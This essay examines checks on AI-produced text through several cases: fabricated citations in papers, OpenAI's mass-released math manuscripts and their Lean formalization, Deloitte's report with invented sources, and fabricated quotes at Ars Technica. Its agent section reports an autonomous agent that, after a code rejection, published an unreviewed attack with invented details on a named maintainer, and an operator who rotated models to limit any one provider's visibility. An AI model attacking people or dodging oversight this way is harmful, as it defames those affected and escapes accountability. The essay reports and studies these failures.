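AI search may have added to the problem at first. The steepest rise in the audit began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and Yin and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents may explain the timing. Xu and colleagues also suspect agents behind a jump in 2025, when 1.61 percent of papers at eight computing conferences had invalid references, up from an average of 0.89 percent over the previous five years. Neither team had records of how the papers were written, so both explanations are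 guesses.

The large audit's data end in August 2025 and the *Lancet* audit's in February 2026. Neither includes papers written with the models of late 2026, so the rate may already have peaked, but no published count would show it yet.

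## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. Software that checks reference lists can't find a mistake like that. But mathematics is one of the few subjects in which software can also check the argument, and nearly half of the manuscripts came with code for checking it.

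### What anyone had checked before the release

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, one per problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). One manuscript runs to 199 pages and proves a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are spaced.

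OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results, but it doesn't mention anyone outside the company checking the manuscripts. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) disputes even the consultation, pointing out that the group's first advice opened by telling AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all.

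In its notes to the collection, OpenAI warned readers that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields). An unformalized result is one without a machine-checkable version.

A sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three withdrawn papers, on algebraic geometry, is dated 18 September, so OpenAI apparently had it for more than two weeks before publication. It is unclear whether an employee, an outside reader or another model found the mistake. None of the three papers had machine-checkable code.

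OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts within days. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix to one outdated citation. A spokesperson described this as the normal process for research manuscripts, in which OpenAI corrects errors that come to light and withdraws papers it can't repair. Each withdrawn paper now carries an explanation of the gap.

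Leech and colleagues agree that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. But a mathematician who posts one paper can hope that a few specialists will read it, whereas no field has enough specialists to read hundreds of papers in a week. The errors found so far affect 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent of the total, but this is weak evidence of how many errors there are.

The number of problems attempted also matters, because a model that rarely reports a flawed proof as correct can still produce many wrong solutions if it attempts far more problems than it solves. In a hypothetical case, a model correctly solves 340 of 4,000 problems and reports flawed proofs as correct for 1 percent of the other 3,660. It then reports about 377 solutions, and roughly one in ten is wrong, so the collection still needs checking.

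### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does this, because there are too many steps to check by hand. OpenAI used Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models can write theorems and proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) notes that Lean is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that it has already checked.

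The website of Lean gives a theorem whose statement fits on one line:

`∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n`

In words, for every whole number *n* greater than 1, there is a prime *k* that divides *n*. The proof starts by checking whether *n* is prime. If it is, it is its own prime factor. If it isn't, some smaller number greater than 1 divides it, and the same argument applies to that number. Starting from 12, for example, the argument might move to 6 and then to 3, which is prime. Lean also requires a reason why this process must end, which is that the numbers keep getting smaller.

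A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. If someone writes (*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², the kernel rejects the step because the middle term should be negative. It checks the ten-thousandth step as strictly as the first, which a human reader can't do. A proof that passes can therefore count as correct without anybody reading it line by line.

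All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. About 55 percent of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so three chosen at random would all lack it about 17 percent of the time. Because a single error led to all three withdrawals, it is fairer to compare them with one random paper, which would lack code about 55 percent of the time. A better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel would have rejected the wrong sign.

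Lean code written by an AI model needs extra tests. Software can find "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and added axioms that assume the result. Lean itself also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, rejects both the view that Lean code settles everything and the view that it settles very little. It adds that nobody had yet run the necessary tests systematically on OpenAI's collection.

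### Whether Lean checked the right statement

Lean's theorem about prime factors depends on a definition of "prime". The website defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that no smaller number, apart from 1, divides. Suppose an agent uses the valid shortcut of testing possible divisors only up to the square root of *n*, but writes *k* × *k* < *n* where it needs *k* × *k* ≤ *n*. The definition then counts 4, 9 and 25 as prime. The theorem is still true under this definition, so Lean accepts a proof of it, and the line that states the theorem does not change. To catch the error, a person has to read the definition and know what a prime is.

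The risk is small when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. The formal statement of the partial Riemann result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and Leech and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room for rigging. A mathematician can check those nine lines and the definitions behind them in an afternoon, and let the machine check the 199 pages. A theorem about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet contain needs new definitions, and somebody has to read each one.

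For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. Paper 194, for instance, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI supplied the code to accompany the paper and never claimed that it proved the main theorem. The Xena post suggests that some of the formalizations were unfinished when OpenAI decided to publish.

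Lean code accompanies 45 percent of the papers, but if 13 percent of that code (38 in 290) doesn't cover the main theorem, Lean has checked the main result of fewer than 40 percent. A reader who sees only the 45 percent figure could easily miss this, just as a reader could miss that a cited source doesn't support a claim.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, displays the original statements beside the formal ones. The site warns that, although Lean has checked the proofs, the match between the two versions is experimental and needs human verification. This is a sensible form of review because it puts the two short texts that a person has to compare next to each other.

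Speed makes such comparisons harder. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of a large formal library but warn that a rushed one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. For instance, if the faulty definition from the prime number example entered a shared library, later authors would build on it, and Lean would correctly check their proofs about the wrong objects.

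### The paper around the proof

A mathematics manuscript also has an introduction, an explanation of the argument, a comparison with earlier results and a list of references. Lean checks only the code, which is in a separate file, so it can't detect an invented source in the references. It will also still report success if someone changes a condition in the written theorem but leaves the code alone. So when an agent revises a manuscript whose proof has passed, somebody needs to compare the new wording with the formal statement again.

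Lean also doesn't test whether a result is new. The theorem about prime factors is already in Euclid's *Elements*, and Lean accepts a proof of it just as it would accept a solution to an open problem. This hardly matters for the well-known problems in OpenAI's collection, because mathematicians know they were open. It matters more for the lemmas used in the proofs, which an author may present as new even though someone published them decades ago in different notation.

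Leech and colleagues call the partial Riemann result unprecedented, but they also quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. These descriptions are consistent, since a new theorem can come from combining known methods, but a paper that does this should say whose methods they are.

### Credit, and the Yang–Mills proof

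On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). But Douglas, Gross and colleagues, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

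The proof is correct, but the text presenting it didn't acknowledge where some of the ideas came from. Checking the code could not have revealed this, because a missing acknowledgement doesn't affect whether one step follows from another. Reference checkers wouldn't have caught it either, because the problem was an omission. Finding it required people who knew the field well enough to recognise the source of the ideas.

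The company had faced similar complaints in August, when some mathematicians accused it of breaking academic norms in an earlier release (Scientific American, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. With Lean, correctness is the easiest part of that promise to keep. Fournier-Facio, one of the critics, argued that a company doing high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everybody else, including giving credit.

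When OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts, it promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. It could have applied that standard before the October release, since nothing forced it to publish everything on one day. Publishing early lets other researchers use and test the results sooner. That is a fairly strong reason to release the papers whose main theorems were checked, since poor citations can be fixed later, though the people left out are harmed somewhat. It is a weaker reason to release the papers without Lean code, because readers also have to find the mathematical errors. Taylor reports that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have a paper checked in Lean, so OpenAI, which has a stronger model, could presumably have checked more of its manuscripts before releasing them.

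### Proofs that few people understand

The Association for Human Mathematics objects that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urges them to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, finds that sentence absurd and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. Aaronson is right that nobody needs an invitation to prove a theorem. But Hardy had only one such unusual correspondent, and the work of reading 722 manuscripts falls on people who had no say in how many were produced.

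Aaronson also cares about human understanding. He expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 groups of papers, they would find many further uses for them, some practical. A correct proof that nobody follows can still serve as a step in another proof, as the partial Riemann result already does in four other manuscripts from the collection. But such a proof gives mathematicians much less help in deciding what to try next.

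Only ten of the results in the manuscripts came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so for the rest a reader can't see which approaches failed or why the successful one seemed promising. Some papers also have to be read together. For example, the 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which shows that no general method can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed.

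Experts' time limits how much of this work people can review. With five experts per problem, as for the Yang–Mills proof, the 372 problems would need 1,860 expert reviews. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes where mathematicians can study the major results, so most of the careful reading will happen after publication.

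## Consultancy and government reports with false sources

In 2025 Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a report that cited invented books and included a false quotation from a court. The consultants who write such a report, the partner responsible for it and the client normally see it before the public does, but none of them stopped this one. The government later released much of the correspondence, so there is an unusually detailed record of who checked what.

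### The commission and the errors

The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that can suspend the benefits of people who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to a procurement notice cited by CFO Dive. Deloitte produced a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a much longer Final Report on 4 July.

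Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a list of doubtful sources that a journalist at the Australian Financial Review sent the department on 22 August. The Final Report repeatedly cited a book about Centrelink, the welfare agency, that it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that the book didn't exist, and neither did a second book attributed to her. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented, and the report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

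Five days later the journalist asked about Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case on robodebt, the government's unlawful scheme for automatically claiming debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, the court's order has no paragraphs with those numbers, and the quotation does not appear in it. The report also used the citation of an unrelated migration case for Amato in three places.

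Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher of health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media.

### What each reviewer checked

Deloitte said in a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), that its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, just before delivering the documents. The team had used them to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte said that the team had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte had told staff in training to compare all AI output with the source materials.

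Much less is public about the partner's review. In an October letter of apology to the department, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This is compatible with the September account if somebody looked over the AI output but skipped a review the firm required. Neither letter identifies the missing step. By December the responsible partner was "retiring", according to Media Dragon's repost of an Australian Financial Review article, *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

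The client's check is easier to reconstruct. On 1 July a department official emailed Deloitte 12 corrections to the draft, nine for broken links and three for page numbers. Somebody had evidently clicked on the links, but the invented books and articles had none. The footnote numbers in the email match those in the final version, so the invented sources were probably already in the draft. The official reported a stray space in the web address in footnotes 134 and 138, but did not mention that both named the "Zealand Productivity Commission".

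The department planned to send any other edits by the end of the next day, and Deloitte was to remove the "draft" watermark the day after that. This left little time for a new check of the 237-page report, though officials may have read earlier drafts.

It is unclear whether anyone checked the references again before the department put the report on its website. Fortune says the report was published in July, but the department secretary's statement, reported by Region, gives 14 August. If the later date is right, the report had been public for only eight days when the journalist wrote.

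After the complaints, department staff went through the references one by one. They marked 46 of about 140 entries in the Final Report as needing review. For nearly half of those, they couldn't find the cited work or concluded that it didn't exist. Many of the others had minor faults, such as a wrong year.

This check was far better than the one in July but still uneven. Five footnotes gave the same wrong number for a Commonwealth Ombudsman report, and the staff flagged only three of them. They also passed a reference in the Statement of Assurance that named the wrong journal for another of Carney's articles.

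### A chatbot, as far as anyone knows

Deloitte's description of the two tasks fits someone giving a chatbot text with an instruction and putting its output in the report. Nothing in the released correspondence suggests that an agent worked on the citations. The people who transferred the text therefore had an obvious opportunity to check it.

The instruction to "complete" the citations probably increased the risk, as asking for citations did in Naboulsi's experiment. If a draft footnote has an author and publisher but no title, a model without access to the right record may supply a plausible one.

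But Deloitte also said it had given the tool the complete source list. Formatting a complete and accurate list shouldn't produce a nonexistent book, let alone six footnotes to it with different page numbers. Either the list already contained false entries or the tool did more than format it. Two web addresses in the footnotes end in fragments such as "+2dewr.gov.au", which resemble the labels ChatGPT displays when it groups several web sources. Someone may have copied references from a ChatGPT answer based on a web search.

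Deloitte had also used a separate set of AI tools to analyse the system's code, with the department's consent. Deloitte's description of those tools is too brief to tell whether they worked as an agent.

### The refund and the corrected report

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned late that generative AI had caused the errors. In a letter of 8 September released by the department (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw objected that Deloitte had never told it this. Deloitte had told the finance department that it had informed her department. Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was about 22 percent of the original price.

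On 3 October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed only the AI tools that the department had approved for analysing code. It did not mention the tools that had caused the errors. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* (2025) pointed out that Deloitte had told the finance department about these tools, which it had used for the citations and the court summary.

Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed the review behind this version, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced it with another on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The page doesn't specify the corrections, so they may have been minor.

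### Whether the conclusions stood regardless

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings. It first said so on the evening of 22 August, a few hours after the department's first email, when it wrote that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. The false court quotation, which was in the main text, emerged five days later. Deloitte then corrected the court summary too and repeated that the findings were unaffected. Because it had reached this conclusion before checking the whole report, there is reason to distrust the assurance, although it may still be correct.

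A fairer test is to remove each false source and see what still supports the claim. By this test, the defence is strong for the technical findings, because Deloitte based them on the system's code, the department's documents and interviews with staff. An invented law book doesn't affect whether software applies a rule correctly.

The replacement references also suggest that much of the text citing false sources was not based on them. Deloitte replaced all six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book with the same chapter, which Crawford wrote with two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security and behaviour with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office and a second article by other authors. If a sentence can stay the same when its source is replaced by one on a different subject, it probably wasn't based on the original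 source.

That helps the findings but makes the report's account of how Deloitte reached them less credible. The Statement of Assurance lists six kinds of evidence, including a review of academic literature. In the original version, the footnote for that review cited Crawford's nonexistent book. In the corrected version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the footnote lists nine works, including Ben Green's article on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. A reader can't tell whether the team read these works before writing its findings or found them afterwards to replace the book.

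The Carney article exists, but it may not support the claim Deloitte cited it for. Deloitte used it to support building the system from separate modules, and the academic who contacted the journalist objected that Carney argues against excessively restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the supposed conflict "misguided" and replied that modular software can make it easier to treat people individually. Deloitte's argument is reasonable, but if Carney doesn't make it, the footnote makes the recommendation seem better supported than it is.

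The false quotation is the hardest of the errors to dismiss as incidental. It stated that the decision-maker has to be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed, and readers would take a judge's words as a statement of the law. The review had to assess whether the system followed social security law, so a passage about what the law requires could affect a finding, although the principle may well be sound and other authorities may support it. In the letter accompanying the corrected version, Deloitte confirmed that the findings were unchanged but did not go through them one by one.

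False sources also suggest that other parts of a text may not have been read carefully. The corrected Statement of Assurance still contains an arithmetic mistake. It reports that about 194,670 people had payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". That is the total divided by four, but a quarter has three months, so the average should be at least 64,890. The figure for demerit points has the same mistake. Nothing connects these errors to AI, and they probably don't change any recommendation, but they understate how many people the system affected each month. They remained after a review that Deloitte called comprehensive.

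The defence is therefore plausible for most of the technical findings but unproven for the legal ones. The department accepted it publicly. A spokesperson quoted by Accounting Times said that the substance of the review remained and the recommendations had not changed. In private, Rishniw had written that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. The department had reason to take both positions if it wanted to act on the report and also recover some of its money.

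### Later cases

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) covered a similar controversy over a Deloitte report for a Canadian provincial government. In 2026, false sources were also found in KPMG's report on AI, South Africa's draft AI policy and the US health department's teen-pregnancy policy. A federal judge found that the US policy cited works that do not exist. The false citations alone don't show that an agent wrote any of these texts.

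The defence that the conclusions are still correct would be more convincing in some cases than in others. KPMG sells advice on AI, so false sources in a report on that subject damage its claim to expertise even if every conclusion is correct. South Africa's policy was a draft, so the government could correct it before anyone had to follow it.

The defence is weakest for the US health department, because American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. A department that cited nonexistent works can't easily justify its policy in court by arguing that it would have reached the same conclusion without them. A consultancy, by contrast, can replace a footnote and keep its recommendation.

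### Why an outsider noticed

According to Accounting Times, some of the invented works were attributed to Rudge's own colleagues, which gave Rudge an advantage that the reviewers at Deloitte and the department probably lacked. To an official, a book on Centrelink by a legal scholar from a respectable publisher looks like something the report should cite, but someone who works in the same small field is likely to wonder why they have never heard of it, and can ask the author.

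The people who signed off on the report also had to consider whether it answered the question, whether its recommendations were workable and whether it was fit to publish. The corrections of 1 July were all valid, but they were about presentation. Department staff would have known far more than Rudge about how the compliance system worked, but that knowledge wouldn't have helped them check a list of legal scholarship.

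Each reviewer could also assume that someone else had checked the sources. The department was paying for expert advice and, as Rishniw wrote, expected "the highest level of quality assurance". A partner can assume that a trained team has followed its training. Two signatures add little protection if neither person has opened the sources. Deloitte included a notice in the corrected Statement that it had not independently verified its supplementary sources, including academic literature, unless it said otherwise.

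Relying on outsiders is a poor substitute, because nobody knows how many similar reports never reach a reader like Rudge. The finance department seems to have had the same worry. It wrote to every Commonwealth agency that had engaged Deloitte in the previous year to ask about wider concerns, and asked the firm how it knew that similar errors had not gone undetected elsewhere.

Before delivery, one person could have confirmed that the roughly 140 references existed in about 12 hours, at five minutes per entry. Source-checking software could have shortened the list of references to check by hand, even with some false alarms. Checking whether each source supported its sentence would have taken longer and required someone who knew the subject. Deloitte could have paid a welfare law scholar for several days of that work with a small part of what it later refunded.

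## An agent that published an attack on a programmer, and the news report about it

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer by name, and as far as anyone can tell, no person had read it first. Two days later the news site Ars Technica covered it in an article that quoted him saying things he had never said. Unlike Deloitte's false footnotes, both texts could directly harm a person who had no part in producing them.

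### The declined code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project was receiving many poor contributions written with coding agents, so it had begun to require that every contribution involve a person who understands the change.

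On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request to replace one function with a faster equivalent. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and leave it to act online. Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers.

According to the agent's own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent then looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions, wrote what it called a "scathing blog post", published it on its website and posted a link under the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted it again. It did not ask anyone for approval at any step in the log. Longterm Wiki's timeline, *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, puts the post 30 to 40 minutes after the closure.

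In about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of protecting a "little fiefdom" out of insecurity. It also called him a hypocrite, because the project had accepted a 25 percent speed-up from him and refused a 36 percent one from the agent. That comparison was misleading, because Shambaugh had himself found and measured the improvement the agent submitted, and had written it up as an exercise for a beginner. In its request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the agent credited the 36 percent to the benchmarks in that write-up, which also gave 24 percent for a second case. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the change anyway. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact.

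The agent soon apologised, but it kept submitting code to other projects. In a second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. Under the pull request, where readers could see the whole exchange, the agent's link received 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, according to Longterm Wiki. Neither figure comes from a survey, but they suggest that the attack mainly persuaded people who had read nothing else about it.

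### What the operator had asked for and seen

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had scheduled tasks for finding projects, opening pull requests and checking for replies. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's files and accounts but not the people the agent wrote to or about. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

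The operator's messages were mostly short, such as "What code did you fix?", "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." By this account, the operator neither asked for the attack nor read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professional. The agent ran for six days after the attack appeared.

The operator also published the agent's personality file, which the agent was supposed to read at the start of each session. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions and not stand down when it is right. Its only real rule is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game". It contains no instruction to attack people who refuse the agent's code. The file also invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say which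 model had added or changed some of the lines, so the operator may not have known exactly what instructions the agent was following that night.

### How far the agent acted alone

The public record shows that the account opened the pull request, published the post and linked to it. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity data, which show it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. Software was almost certainly running the account, since one person could hardly keep that up by hand. The attack came about eight hours into that period, but the data don't show whether the operator had just told the agent to retaliate. The speed of the post doesn't settle this either, because a person with a chatbot could also have produced its 1,100 words in half an hour.

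The evidence of what the operator did is little more than the operator's own account. The agent commented that its instructions to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, which fits that account. But it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself those instructions, so its comments are unreliable evidence. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server. This probably destroyed the best evidence.

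Shambaugh believes the operator's claim that the attack was unplanned. That seems reasonable, because the messages and the personality file are embarrassing, and someone inventing a defence could have invented a better one. But an operator who had ordered the attack would have a strong reason to deny it.

Shambaugh also argues that the answer hardly matters, because either way it is now easy to attack someone's reputation and hard to trace who did it. He is right from the victim's point of view, but the answer matters a lot for human review, because an operator who wanted the attack published would have approved it.

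### Who could have stopped the post

If the operator's account is true, a release check was the only review point that would reliably have stopped the attack. A reviewer could not have foreseen it from the scheduled tasks, and by the time the operator asked about blog updates, any update was already public. A careful reader of the personality file might have worried about the order not to stand down, but would hardly have predicted this. A classifier like Claude Code's might also have let the post through, because it mainly checks what the operator has authorised, and this operator evidently expected the agent to blog.

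The operator could have checked the blog quickly. According to Longterm Wiki, 26 posts appeared on the agent's site between 8 and 12 February. If each was as long as the attack and took five minutes to read, the operator could have read them all in a little over two hours. Rejecting the attack needed no expertise. An operator who didn't want to attack anyone would probably have rejected it after reading its title, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

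The agent's code needed a maintainer's approval to enter matplotlib, but the agent could publish a post about that maintainer without any review. An operator with little time could therefore have let the agent submit pull requests on its own and approved only its blog posts and comments. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health made a similar choice by keeping messages to other people out of auto mode.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars agents from opening pull requests or commenting. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a related Python library, requires a person to check and submit generated code. These rules may save maintainers some work, but they don't apply to a website that the agent controls.

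### The quotations Shambaugh never wrote

Ars Technica published its report, *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, on Friday 13 February under the names of Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland. Some of the sentences it attributed to Shambaugh's blog were not there. In one, still available in a repost on another site, he warns of "a new form of pressure on volunteer maintainers". He had written, more bluntly, that "an AI attempted to bully its way into your software".

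The invented sentences were close enough to his views that an editor had no obvious reason to doubt them. One mentioned "supply chain gatekeepers", and searching his post for "supply chain" would have found a match. Only a search for a longer part of the sentence would have shown that it wasn't in the post.

Ars had not contacted Shambaugh before publication. He noticed the quotations himself and used his second post to ask for a correction. His blog blocks AI software from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations.

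Edwards gave a somewhat different explanation. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, a digest of press coverage, quotes him as saying he was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. He had tried to use an experimental tool based on Claude Code to extract "relevant verbatim source material". Particle.news' *Ars Technica Retracts Story After AI-Fabricated Quotes Were Attributed to a Source* adds that he also used ChatGPT, accepted responsibility for not verifying the text, and said Orland had no role in the error. Neither summary makes clear which tool produced the false sentences.

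Ars pulled the article that same Friday, according to a staff message that a reader copied into the comments under Shambaugh's post. Two days later, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a retraction, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026). Fisher admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations, called this "a serious failure of our standards" and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the full text and state the specific reason for the retraction, because some readers had concluded that the story itself was false. Ars later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed.

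Ars had a written policy that required journalists to label AI-generated material clearly, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. But journalists can label only material they know is AI-generated, and Edwards apparently thought these sentences were Shambaugh's own. The policy would have worked only if somebody had also compared the quotations with the blog.

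Shambaugh sees the retraction as accountability working. Ars has a reputation to lose, more than 1,300 people commented on its statement, and it corrected the record within days, whereas nobody could hold the agent's anonymous operator to account. The contrast is fair, but the correction depended on Shambaugh reading the article that misquoted him and having a blog where he could object. It also didn't reach every copy of the article, and at least one repost still had the false quotations.

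### A separate check for names and quotations

Anyone who read the agent's post before publication would have seen that it was a personal attack. But even a careful reader of the Ars article would not have spotted the false quotations, because nothing in them looked wrong. An operator who only reads an agent's report before release can therefore catch failures like the attack but miss failures like the false quotations.

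A quotation is supposed to reproduce someone's exact words, so it is unusually easy to check. A person can open the source and search for six or seven consecutive words in under a minute. Judging whether a source supports a paraphrase takes much longer, about ten minutes per sentence for Hirsch and colleagues' labellers.

Software can run the same search on saved copies of the sources. If a page blocks AI tools, as Shambaugh's does, a person has to check it in a browser. A checking tool that can't open a page should mark the quotation as unchecked.

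The Longterm Wiki timeline contains an error that this search would have caught. It quotes Shambaugh as acknowledging that it is "trivial to prompt your bot" into such behaviour while staying in control. The quotation is not in the blog post the timeline cites. Further down, the page attributes almost identical words to the programmer Simon Willison, who had written about the affair on his blog.

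A match doesn't guarantee that a quotation is fair. The timeline also quotes Shambaugh's remark that "the appropriate emotional response is terror". He did write that, but just before it he wrote that he could handle a blog post and found angry young agents "funny, almost endearing". His terror was about what such agents might do to other people. A reviewer can catch this kind of distortion by taking a few more seconds to read the sentences on either side of a quotation.

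A reviewer should do more than run a search to check claims about named people. A reviewer can check what Shambaugh did against the public record, and the discussion of the task would have shown why he closed the request. No record could show that he closed it out of insecurity, so a reviewer should cut a claim like that unless the person has said it themselves. Asking the person before publication also helps. The email takes a few minutes to write, but waiting for a reply can delay the text by a day or more.

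Legal liability aside, these claims deserve priority even in a report that nobody can check completely. If the heat pump report gives a wrong price, much of the harm falls on the city, which can correct the error. But if it falsely accuses a landlord of overcharging tenants, the harm falls on the landlord, who may never reach everyone who read the accusation. Shambaugh spent hours on his first reply, and considered himself unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his personal information from data brokers.

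Suppose the heat pump report contains 20 quotations and five claims about named landlords. At a minute per quotation and ten minutes per claim, a person could check them all in 70 minutes.

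## Courts and the EU, where law requires a person to answer for the text

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh stayed anonymous, so nobody could hold the operator to account. Whoever signs a brief filed in a US court answers for its contents, however the text was produced. The EU's AI Act has a looser rule. Since August 2026, it has required publishers to label some AI-generated texts unless a person has reviewed them and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

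### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers civil cases in US federal courts. Whoever signs and files a document certifies that, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, they believe its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to, and its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. People without a lawyer sign for themselves and certify the same things. The signature doesn't guarantee that the document is correct, but a lawyer who cites a decision without opening it will struggle to show that they made a reasonable inquiry.

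The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023. A man was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to the airline's request to dismiss the claim. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings like this one. The lawyer who signed the brief had left the research to a colleague and not read the cases. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

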